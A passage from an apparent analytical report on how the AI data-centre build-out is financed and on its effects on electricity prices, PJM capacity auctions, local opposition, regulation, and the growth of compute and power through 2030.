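Suppose Anthropic stops paying when it still owes $20 billion to the A groups and $4.5 billion to the B group, and the racks sell for $12 billion. The A lenders receive the $12 billion and Broadcom pays them the other $8 billion, while the B lenders recover nothing. If the racks sell for $22 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B lenders recover $2 billion. Broadcom's guarantee is capped at a reported $29 billion.

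The difference between the 8.5% and 5.75% rates, which comes to $660 million a year on the A2 loans, gives an idea of what the guarantee is worth. Epoch AI points out that this is an upper limit, because the A2 lenders also accept a lower rate in return for being repaid before the B group.

Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic's chips, with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. They will lease the data centres to the cloud company Fluidstack, which will lease them to Anthropic. The debt comes to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, or more than 85% of the typical cost of a data centre without its computing hardware. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. In return for its promise at one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York State, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. The $3.2 billion of debt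 for that site still carries an interest rate of 7.75%, which suggests that lenders see real risks, such as construction delays, even with Google's support.

### When suppliers finance their customers

In these deals, Google and Broadcom support a customer that buys their chips. Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's money or guarantee can help the customer buy the supplier's own products.

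In the best-known example, Nvidia said in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would receive shares in return. OpenAI could spend the cash on renting computing from a cloud company, which could use the rent to buy more Nvidia chips. Nvidia would then count part of its own investment as revenue. *The economics of the AI boom*, an essay on a personal website, argues that such loops make the revenue behind AI loans less solid than it looks. The essay also reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion by March 2026, when its chief executive said the $100 billion was "not in the cards".

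Supplier finance is common and often harmless. Makers of aircraft and tractors lend to their buyers, who repay the loans from what the machines earn. The supplier knows the equipment well and can resell it, so it may be better placed than a bank to take the risk. If the buyer has paying customers of its own, the loan only delays the supplier's payment.

Supplier financing hides weak demand when the customer would not buy without it and can't repay from its own sales. Suppose a supplier sells chips for $10 billion that cost $2.5 billion to make, and lends the customer the full price. It reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion at once. If the customer never pays, the supplier has lost only the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips, but the reported profit was never real. Investors who valued the supplier on that profit could lose far more than $2.5 billion. A supplier with Nvidia's margins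 can therefore afford to lend generously, which is a reason to look closely at its customers.

By this test, the loop between Nvidia and OpenAI cannot explain much of Nvidia's growth. Even if all $30 billion had come back as sales, it would equal 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the first three quarters of its current fiscal year. Anthropic's case also looks more like ordinary supplier finance. The B lenders put in $4.5 billion without a guarantee, and Anthropic's annualised revenue has risen from less than $9 billion in November 2025 to $81 billion. OpenAI is harder to judge because it plans to spend about as much on compute in 2026 as its annualised revenue, so it depends on investors for much of its other spending.

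The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 circular transactions since 2023 and found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, explain what could happen if a company that had received such an investment got into difficulty. Its suppliers would have to lower their revenue forecasts, as they would after losing any customer, but the shares they held in the company would also lose value and the debt in the deals would become riskier.

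### Oracle's contract with OpenAI

Oracle has taken the largest risk on a single customer relative to its size. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle at a reported $60 billion a year, which implies a term of about five years. Oracle has to pay for most of the capacity before OpenAI pays to use it. Oracle's capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, up from 47% four years earlier, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity that year and plans to raise about $40 billion more in the current fiscal year.

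Oracle has also signed leases that last 15 to 19 years and begin between its 2027 and 2029 fiscal years. They total almost three times its planned capex for fiscal 2027. If OpenAI left after five years, Oracle would still owe 10 to 14 years of rent on the buildings it had leased for OpenAI. Other tenants would be easy to find in today's shortage but might be hard to find in a glut. On 9 July 2026 the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the lowest level that still counts as investment grade. It cited rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Another cut would matter more, because some funds are not allowed to hold bonds below investment grade.

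OpenAI's commitments have changed several times. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. That total evidently included non-binding plans, such as the one with Nvidia. In February 2026 the press reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year. In AIStockWire's later list of signed contracts, OpenAI accounts for $730 billion. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion, including the $100 billion added in February 2026) total $688 billion.

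These totals cover different periods, so the fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion overstates the change, but the yearly average still fell by about a third. OpenAI seems to have dropped or postponed its least definite plans and kept the large contracts, including the one with Oracle.

### The warnings

Central banks and international organisations have become more worried over the past year. In December 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. In January 2026 *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a study from the Bank for International Settlements, described the risks to financial stability as moderate. In April the IMF considered the effect of circular financing modest for the time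 being, but by October it listed an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks to the financial system.

The Bank of England gave its strongest warning on 26 November 2026, when its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concluded that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. The industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank thinks this may be pushing up interest rates for other borrowers.

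The Bank also put the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at just over $4 trillion. The commitments include leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) stresses that the total is not a count of losses. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the six companies covered as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Alphabet's $1.08 trillion of purchase and lease commitments would make up more than a quarter of the total. Companies receive chips, buildings and power in return for most of this money, so the commitments are dangerous mainly if the companies no longer need what they have ordered.

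Private credit is harder to track than bonds. Investment funds negotiate these loans directly with borrowers and usually hold them until they mature. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, nearly 8% of all their loans, and that the total could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. The funds charged AI borrowers almost the same margin over standard interest rates as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1. Yet share prices implied that AI companies would do far better than others. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or stock market investors were overestimating future profits.

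Lenders could reasonably charge an average rate even if shareholders expected exceptional profits, because a lender gains nothing when a company does better than planned. But for the same reason, they would charge more if the range of outcomes were unusually wide, as it is for AI. The Bank of England reports that lower-rated borrowers linked to AI have since had to pay more interest relative to safe bonds.

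Aldasoro and colleagues put US investment in data centres and chip factories at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025. That was close to the size of the American shale oil boom of the 2010s, and half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom of the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s was more than five times as large relative to GDP. On average, economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point after such booms ended, and it slowed most after the dot-com boom, which was one of the smaller ones. The comparison now understates AI investment, since the largest companies' quarterly capex grew by 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

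### Whether money will run short

The main reply to these warnings is that the biggest borrowers are very profitable. Alphabet's operating profit rose by 30% in the quarter when its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion. Each of the five companies except Oracle has total debt of about one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or less. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that investment is already higher relative to depreciation than at the dot-com peak, but that the financing is not yet as fragile. In 2021 S&P 500 companies held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capex, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak, and they have been spending that reserve since.

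Some of these reserves may not last long. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) puts Meta's cash and securities at more than $82 billion. The Israeli newspaper Globes (2026) reports that S&P expects Meta's cash deficit to reach $71 billion in 2027 and changed the outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative at the end of October. With a deficit of that size, Meta's reserve would last little more than a year. Meta is creating a new class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

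By a rough estimate, the five companies can probably fund next year's plans. At the rate of the first nine months, their operating cash flow will be about $724 billion in 2026. If it grows by 23%, it will reach $890 billion in 2027. Capex of $1.1 trillion, the analysts' consensus for hyperscalers, would leave about $210 billion to raise, and the $1.3 trillion implied by Epoch AI's trend would leave about $410 billion. Investors are buying more than $305 billion of hyperscaler bonds this year, so neither amount looks impossible. But the companies also need to pay dividends and replace maturing bonds, and they would compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for money.

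Epoch AI argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit even for the developers. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders supplied nearly all of the $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. Anthropic did not need the cash itself because lenders were willing to fund the plan on the strength of its promise to pay for the capacity. Developers now have far more revenue, and lenders will learn from the first deals how well such loans perform.

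This is good evidence that lenders will finance a fast-growing developer with strong partners, but weaker evidence that they will do so on a much larger scale, because the guarantees have to grow too. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW for several developers by 2028 through the same platform. At the cost of the first deal, that would take about $690 billion. To keep the same proportions, Broadcom would have to guarantee $600 billion of it, when its revenue from AI chips and networking was $16.7 billion in a recent quarter. Lenders would therefore have to accept far more risk without a guarantee, as the B group did at 8.5%, or wait until the developers' own profits were large enough to reassure them.

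## From 2025: electricity bills, local opposition and new rules

A data centre shares power plants and lines with other electricity customers, so it can change their bills. Bills rise if the utility has to build more plants or lines and charges everyone for them, but fall if the existing system has spare capacity, because the utility can then spread its fixed costs over more sales.

Suppose a utility's plants and lines cost $1 billion a year and its customers use 10 TWh a year. A data centre then opens and uses another 2 TWh a year, an average draw of about 230 MW. All customers pay the same rate, and the table leaves out fuel costs.

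| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| It opens, and the utility has spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 12 TWh | 8.3 cents |
| It opens, and the utility must build more | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents |
| It closes after the utility has built more | $1.4 billion | 10 TWh | 14.0 cents |

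Other customers gain if the new plants and lines cost less than $200 million a year, which is what the data centre pays at the old rate of 10 cents. They lose if the cost is higher, unless the data centre pays the difference. Regulators worry most about the outcome in the last row, because the remaining customers have to pay for equipment that nobody needs.

### What has happened to prices

Berkeley Lab found in 2025 that American states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have lower average retail prices. Ostrovsky adds that between 2020 and 2025 prices often rose less than the national average in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres are especially concentrated. Part of this correlation may exist because developers look for cheap power. The data also cover years when many utilities still had spare capacity.

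The strongest evidence of higher bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC. Wholesale power there cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. According to Ostrovsky, PJM's independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres.

According to the April edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), the total cost rose by $58.75 per MWh, to $136.53. Energy, meaning the electricity itself, made up 73% of the increase. Capacity charges, which pay power plants for being available, made up 24%, so "up to a quarter" probably refers to the whole increase in capacity charges. Most of the increase in energy costs came in January and February. By March energy cost $40.39 per MWh, hardly more than $39.66 a year earlier, so winter weather probably explains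 more of the spike than data centres do.

In July Monitoring Analytics estimated that wholesale power would have cost $103.40 per MWh in the first half of 2026, instead of $114.50, if data centres had not raised capacity charges. For a household using 800 kilowatt-hours a month, the difference is about $9 a month if its supplier passes on the full amount. The true effect could be larger, because the estimate leaves out any increase that data centres caused in energy and transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026).

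These findings are compatible because Berkeley Lab looked at average retail prices across the country over several years, while the PJM estimate covers a region that has recently run short of capacity. In the example above, the two findings correspond to the second and third rows.

### PJM's capacity auction

PJM uses an auction to make sure enough power plants will be available when demand is highest. It forecasts peak demand for a future year, which runs from June to May, and adds a reserve. Plant owners then offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Every accepted plant receives the same price, including plants that have been running for decades.

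A small increase in demand can therefore be very expensive. Suppose PJM needs 149,000 MW and can buy it all for $50 per megawatt per day, at a total cost of $2.7 billion a year. If data centres add 1,000 MW and the owner of the next plant asks for $300, every plant receives $300 and the total rises to $16.4 billion. The data centres pay $110 million of that. Other customers pay $13.6 billion more than before for the same capacity.

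Actual prices have risen even more steeply than in this example. The prices below come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. The demand figures come from Monitoring Analytics.

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt per day | Data-centre demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | not given |
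| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7.9 GW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 12.0 GW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17.1 GW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21.5 GW |

For a home that adds 3 kilowatts to peak demand, capacity costs under $3 a month at the first price and almost $30 at the last. Many customers pay less because their suppliers own power plants or have long contracts. New Jersey's customers are fully exposed to PJM's markets, and Lahvis and colleagues report that average bills there rose by 17–20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

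The last three auctions all cleared at a price cap that PJM had agreed with state governors. The market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in the first two of those auctions, according to Utility Dive. The monitor attributed $29.4 billion of capacity charges in the last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centres.

So far, high prices have attracted few of the new plants they are meant to encourage. Lahvis and colleagues point out that the auction fixes the price for only one year, which is little help to an investor whose plant will take years to build. Turbines are also scarce, and nobody knows how much demand will appear. In the July 2026 auction, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its target (PJM, 2026). It still expects a reserve of 14.7% above peak demand, so the shortfall raises the risk of blackouts but does not make them certain. PJM scheduled the next auction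 for December.

### The dispute over PJM's forecasts

Critics argue that part of the shortage customers are paying for exists only in forecasts. The market monitor's $29.4 billion includes the effect of data centres that PJM expects but that have not yet opened, and utilities' forecasts can count the same project several times. RTO Insider quotes a former senior director at Google who thought there could be five to ten times as many connection requests as data centres that get built. Even so, PJM barely reduced the utilities' figures in its 2025 forecast.

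In January 2026 PJM cut its forecast for the 2028 summer peak by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%, partly because it had checked data-centre requests more carefully, according to POWER Magazine (2026). Utility Dive reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the cuts reflected delays rather than weak demand.

Another objection is that PJM underestimates supply. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's planning model and concluded that it undercounts the capacity of existing plants by 3.8 GW. They argue that PJM ignores the extra power that turbines produce in cold air, and gives owners too little credit for protecting their plants against winter weather. They estimate that this cost customers $6.7 billion in the auction for 2025/26 and $4.9 billion in the next one. The three work at SemiAnalysis, which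 sells access to the rebuilt model, and outsiders have had little chance to check it. But costs of that size are plausible, because small changes in supply can move the price paid to every plant.

The case against the demand forecasts became much stronger in November. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, Jefferies estimated that the shortfall for 2028/29 could be as small as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At that level, more than 90% of the shortage announced in July would have disappeared within four months, before anyone could have built a new plant.

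Lower forecasts alone might not have reduced the July price by much, because PJM would still have been slightly short of its target. But if Boswall and colleagues are also right about supply, PJM would have had about 3 GW more than it needed. Bad forecasts and data centres can both explain the high prices, since data centres raised bills largely because PJM expected so many of them. Customers do not get their money back if some of those data centres never open.

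Texas has attracted many data centres but has no capacity auction. Its power plants earn money mainly by selling electricity, so a high demand forecast does not automatically add a charge to customers' bills. Ostrovsky reports that prices in Texas rose in line with the national average and much less than in PJM's area. This supports the critics, but Texas has also added solar panels and batteries faster than most states, which may partly explain the smaller rise. Texas customers also face the risk that prices can soar when power runs short.

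### Local opposition

Electricity bills have helped to make data centres unpopular. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. In a Pew survey in July and August, 54% said that data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Both results appear in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*.

People living near a site also complain about water use, the loss of farmland and a constant hum from cooling equipment. In *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026) cite noise measurements of 40 to 59 decibels in nearby communities. Long exposure to noise can disturb sleep, but they found little systematic research on data centres in particular.

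Opposition has stopped some projects and changed others:

- In Indianapolis, Google withdrew its plan for a large campus in September 2025, shortly before a council vote that it was likely to lose.
- In Tucson, Arizona, the city council unanimously refused in August 2025 to annex the site of a project called Project Blue, which would have used the city's water. The developer continued outside the city limits with a design that needs much less water.
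- In Saline Township, Michigan, the board rejected a data centre in September 2025. The developer sued, and the township settled within weeks because it could not easily afford a long court case. The site is now part of OpenAI's Stargate project.

When local officials refuse a project, negotiations often follow. AIAIAI.FYI lists eight large projects that opponents have contested, blocked or stopped, alongside 96 sites that are operating or under construction. The list of contested projects is far from complete because many developers withdraw before a project becomes widely known.

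### Who pays under the new rules

State regulators have mostly responded with special tariffs, which are separate prices and contract terms for very large customers. Ohio approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. For up to 12 years, new data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they reserve, even if they use less. If the data centre in the earlier example had reserved all the new equipment on these terms and then closed, other customers would have had to cover $60 million a year instead of $400 million.

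AEP Ohio's tariff covers only the grid, because its customers buy their electricity separately. Virginia's regulator went further for the utility Dominion, which owns power plants. From 2027, customers of 25 MW or more will also have to pay for at least 60% of the generating capacity they reserve, under 14-year contracts. Neither tariff prevents a data centre from raising the price of capacity for everyone else in PJM's auction.

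In January, PJM (2026) tried to address that problem itself by giving new large customers a choice. They can pay for new power plants to supply their demand and get a faster connection, or they can connect without new supply and accept power cuts when there is a shortage. The market monitor would prefer to have data centres buy capacity in an auction separate from the main one.

PJM also plans a one-off "backstop" purchase of new capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years. PJM (2026) said in a July letter that its board had rejected a voluntary version because too few buyers might sign up. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power, approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* that PJM then had to delay the purchase.

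In its revised October plan, PJM (2026) proposes to divide the cost according to the growth in large customers' demand in each area. It would charge electricity suppliers, and each state would decide which retail customers ultimately pay (Patel, 2026, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*). Boswall and colleagues warned in August that no state had yet passed the necessary rules. If the expected data centres did not open, households could have to pay for the contracts until 2043.

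The size of that risk depends on the forecast. At PJM's maximum average price of $555 per megawatt per day, buying 6,831 MW would cost $1.4 billion a year, or about $21 billion over 15 years. Buying 630 MW would cost less than $2 billion over the same period. PJM plans to take bids in March 2027, so it has some time to learn which amount is closer to what it will need.

States have traditionally set connection rules. In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, proposed that FERC oversee connections to the transmission grid for customers above 20 MW, and that those customers pay the full cost of the upgrades they need. This would protect other customers from paying for new lines, but it would not by itself add power plants.

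Texas passed a law in June 2025 to deal with the risk of blackouts. New customers of 75 MW or more must allow the grid operator to cut their power in an emergency, before it has to disconnect homes. Developers must also pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. The fee makes speculative applications more expensive, although it is trivial for a serious project.

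Some local governments have temporarily stopped approving data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project. New York's governor intervened with an executive order in July 2026. A local moratorium can protect residents from noise and construction, but it does little to limit their electricity bills if they share a power market with places that keep building data centres.

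In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres. Anthropic promised in February to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to supply or buy new power for their data centres and pay for the related infrastructure.

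These promises protect other customers better if "paying for their own power" means adding new supply rather than buying power at the market price. In the auction example, the data centres paid the full market price for 1,000 MW, and everyone else still paid $13.6 billion more. If the data centres had built 1,000 MW of new plants instead, the price would have stayed at $50. The White House pledge calls for new supply, but it is voluntary, and the shortage of turbines makes it hard to fulfil quickly.

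Ireland has made a similar requirement compulsory. For several years it allowed almost no new data-centre connections around Dublin. In December 2025 its energy regulator decided to allow them again, with conditions. Data centres must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand, and must obtain 80% of their yearly electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland. Developers therefore bear most of the cost of new supply, which may lead some to build in another country.

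### Whether limits reduce building or move it

Singapore is the clearest example of construction moving elsewhere. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with tight limits. Developers turned to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, where land and power were also cheaper. Singapore-based DayOne now has two sites there with a combined capacity of 895 MW, according to the Epoch AI estimates that AIAIAI.FYI uses. Both are among the largest AI data centres outside the United States.

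Ireland's restrictions took years to have much effect on electricity use. Data centres' consumption rose by 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, because sites with existing connections were still filling up. American moratoria will probably work slowly too, since most exempt projects that already have permits.

In the United States, some of the apparent reduction is in projects that developers might never have built. Requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after it introduced its tariff. A developer with a customer and financing has little reason to abandon a project over a minimum payment, so much of the 17 GW drop probably came from speculative or duplicate requests. Some real projects have also moved. Boswall and colleagues say many developers have given up on PJM's area and are going elsewhere or generating their own power.

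So far there is little sign that opposition has reduced data centre construction nationally. According to SemiAnalysis, construction starts reached a record in 2026, the same year the polls found such strong opposition. Without the opposition, though, companies might have built even more. Moving a project to another state also delays the computing it would provide. Developers will find it harder to move if many states adopt strict rules at once, particularly because the places with quick grid connections are already attracting projects that other places turn away.

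## From 2026 to 2030: what continued growth would require

Forecasters of AI progress follow investment because larger training runs have produced better models, and larger runs cost more. The compute used to train the most advanced models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI. The cost of training them has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Without that growth in spending, compute would have grown less than twofold a year.

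The same relationship holds for the whole industry:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Hyperscalers' capex has grown about 1.7-fold a year, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing 2.5 by 1.7 suggests that a dollar buys 47% more compute each year. Epoch AI measured this directly by dividing the peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, and found an increase of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

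The close match is partly luck, because the series cover different things. Capex includes buildings and Amazon's warehouses but leaves out other companies' purchases, while the chip data cover buyers worldwide. The series diverge widely in individual years.

| Growth on the previous year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four largest hyperscalers | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Worldwide spending on AI chips | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
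| Compute per dollar of those chips | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Total compute of those chips | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

The last three rows come from Epoch AI's sales data, in constant dollars. Spending on chips tripled in 2024, probably because companies were devoting more of their budgets to AI and Nvidia could fill more of its orders. In 2025 chip spending grew no faster than capex, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips nearly doubled the compute each dollar bought. A forecast that converts capex into compute at a constant rate can therefore be badly wrong for a single year.

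Compute per dollar may also improve more slowly in future. Epoch AI puts the historical rate at about 30% a year. At that rate, spending would have to grow 1.9-fold a year to keep chip capacity growing 2.5-fold.

### If spending keeps growing by 70% a year

Epoch AI's trend puts capex for the five largest hyperscalers at $770 billion in 2026, and the table extends this to 2030 at 70% growth a year. The GDP figures start from about $32 trillion for the United States and $111 trillion for the world in 2026, the values implied by Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The table assumes both grow by 5% a year, including inflation.

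| Year | Capex on the trend | Relative to US GDP | Relative to world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.77 trillion | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 2028 | $2.2 trillion | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 2029 | $3.8 trillion | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| 2030 | $6.4 trillion | 16.5% | 4.8% |

If the trend continued, spending by five companies in 2030 would be almost as large a share of US GDP as all private investment in the country is today. Some of that money would go abroad, so the share spent in the United States would be lower. Even so, the companies' total spending would pass 5% of GDP in 2028. Goldman Sachs finds that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5%.

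Counting only AI investment leads to a similar conclusion. Goldman Sachs counts each hyperscaler's capex above its 2022 level as AI investment, then adds spending by private companies and companies outside the United States. It estimates about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. If both grew 70% a year, worldwide investment would reach $8.4 trillion in 2030, about 6% of world GDP, and US investment would reach $4.9 trillion, about 12% of US GDP.

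Goldman Sachs does not expect this. It forecasts that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, which implies growth of less than 20% in 2028. Its leading indicators, which include memory purchases and GPU rental prices, are near the top of their range since 2022. That makes an immediate slowdown unlikely, but the indicators are of little use for predicting investment in 2029.

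### How much AI investment adds to US growth

Official statistics have no category for AI, so economists have to estimate AI investment from other categories. Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. The total includes data-centre construction, estimated spending on networking equipment, and spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend. If businesses have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, this method understates AI's share.

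AI investment can be a large share of GDP and still add little to GDP growth. GDP measures production inside the country, so statisticians count an imported server as investment and then subtract it as an import. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $4 billion.

AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). About half of this trade is with Taiwan and Mexico. Fortune (2026) reports that AI-related imports added about $200 billion to the US trade deficit.

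*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimates AI's contribution to GDP growth with and without imports. The table gives the estimates, as reported by Axios, in percentage points of annualised growth.

| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment before imports | +0.75 | +1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
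| Net contribution | +0.14 | +0.73 |

AI investment accounted for about a third of the economy's 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026. In the previous quarter it added very little, because most of the spending went on imports. These figures are net of imports, but they may still be too high because they subtract only computers, peripherals and parts, which make up roughly half of AI-related imports. The other half includes networking, electrical and cooling equipment.

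Claims that AI produced most of America's growth in 2025 generally ignored imports. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment that year at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo. The research firm Pantheon attributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% growth in the first three quarters to AI-related sectors (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). The two estimates are fairly close, and much lower than the early claims. Imports reduced growth again in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *AI-related imports prove to be drag on US growth* (2026).

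This dispute is only about the building phase. If AI later makes workers more productive, the US economy will gain wherever the chips came from. Spending as a share of GDP is the better measure of how long spending can keep growing, because companies have to pay for equipment whether it is imported or made in the US.

### Power for the largest training run

EPRI's paper projects that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. It uses a simple formula:

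growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

Power demand grows more slowly than training compute when chips become more efficient and longer training runs spread the work over more days. In the past, training compute grew about fourfold a year, efficiency by 40% and run length by 26%, so power grew about 2.3-fold a year (4 / (1.4 × 1.26)).

The paper assumes that efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% a year until 2030. The higher figure includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which could double the calculations done per watt. The paper projects that training runs will lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, because many already take more than 100 days. A run of more than 14 or 15 months would be pointless, since a developer who started later with better chips and methods could finish at the same time with a better model.

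With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, these assumptions give:

4.2 / (1.52 × 1.20) ≈ 2.3

4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9

The paper also varied the growth of compute and drew random combinations of all three rates. In the middle 80% of the results, power grew 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year, starting from about 100 MW in early 2025.

The main weakness is that the three rates affect each other. If runs stop getting longer, developers may accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. The paper also does not model whether anyone can supply the power, so the upper end shows what the trend would require and may not be achievable.

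Construction has so far kept ahead of the projection. At the paper's growth rates, the largest training run would need roughly 400 to 700 MW by late 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle site alone had 1,037 MW of IT power in November. But Epoch AI cautions that a whole data centre is not necessarily running one training job. The new sites could support larger runs, but the largest with a public estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations, according to Epoch AI.

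The low end of the range for 2030, 4 GW, looks achievable. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or roughly 3 GW including cooling, so one somewhat larger site or two linked ones could supply enough power. A 16 GW training run would need many sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first.

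The paper's projection for all AI data centres already looks too low. The paper assumed about 10 GW worldwide in 2025 and projected more than 100 GW by 2030. Epoch AI has since estimated the total at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. At the paper's growth rate of 60% to 70% a year, it would reach 100 GW in 2028.

### Developers' share of the world's compute

By taking a larger share of the chip supply, leading developers can for a time increase their compute faster than that supply grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of these developers was using at the end of 2025.

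| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million then in operation. OpenAI's compute had grown about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of d each year and the world's by w, then

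share after t years = starting share × (d / w)^t

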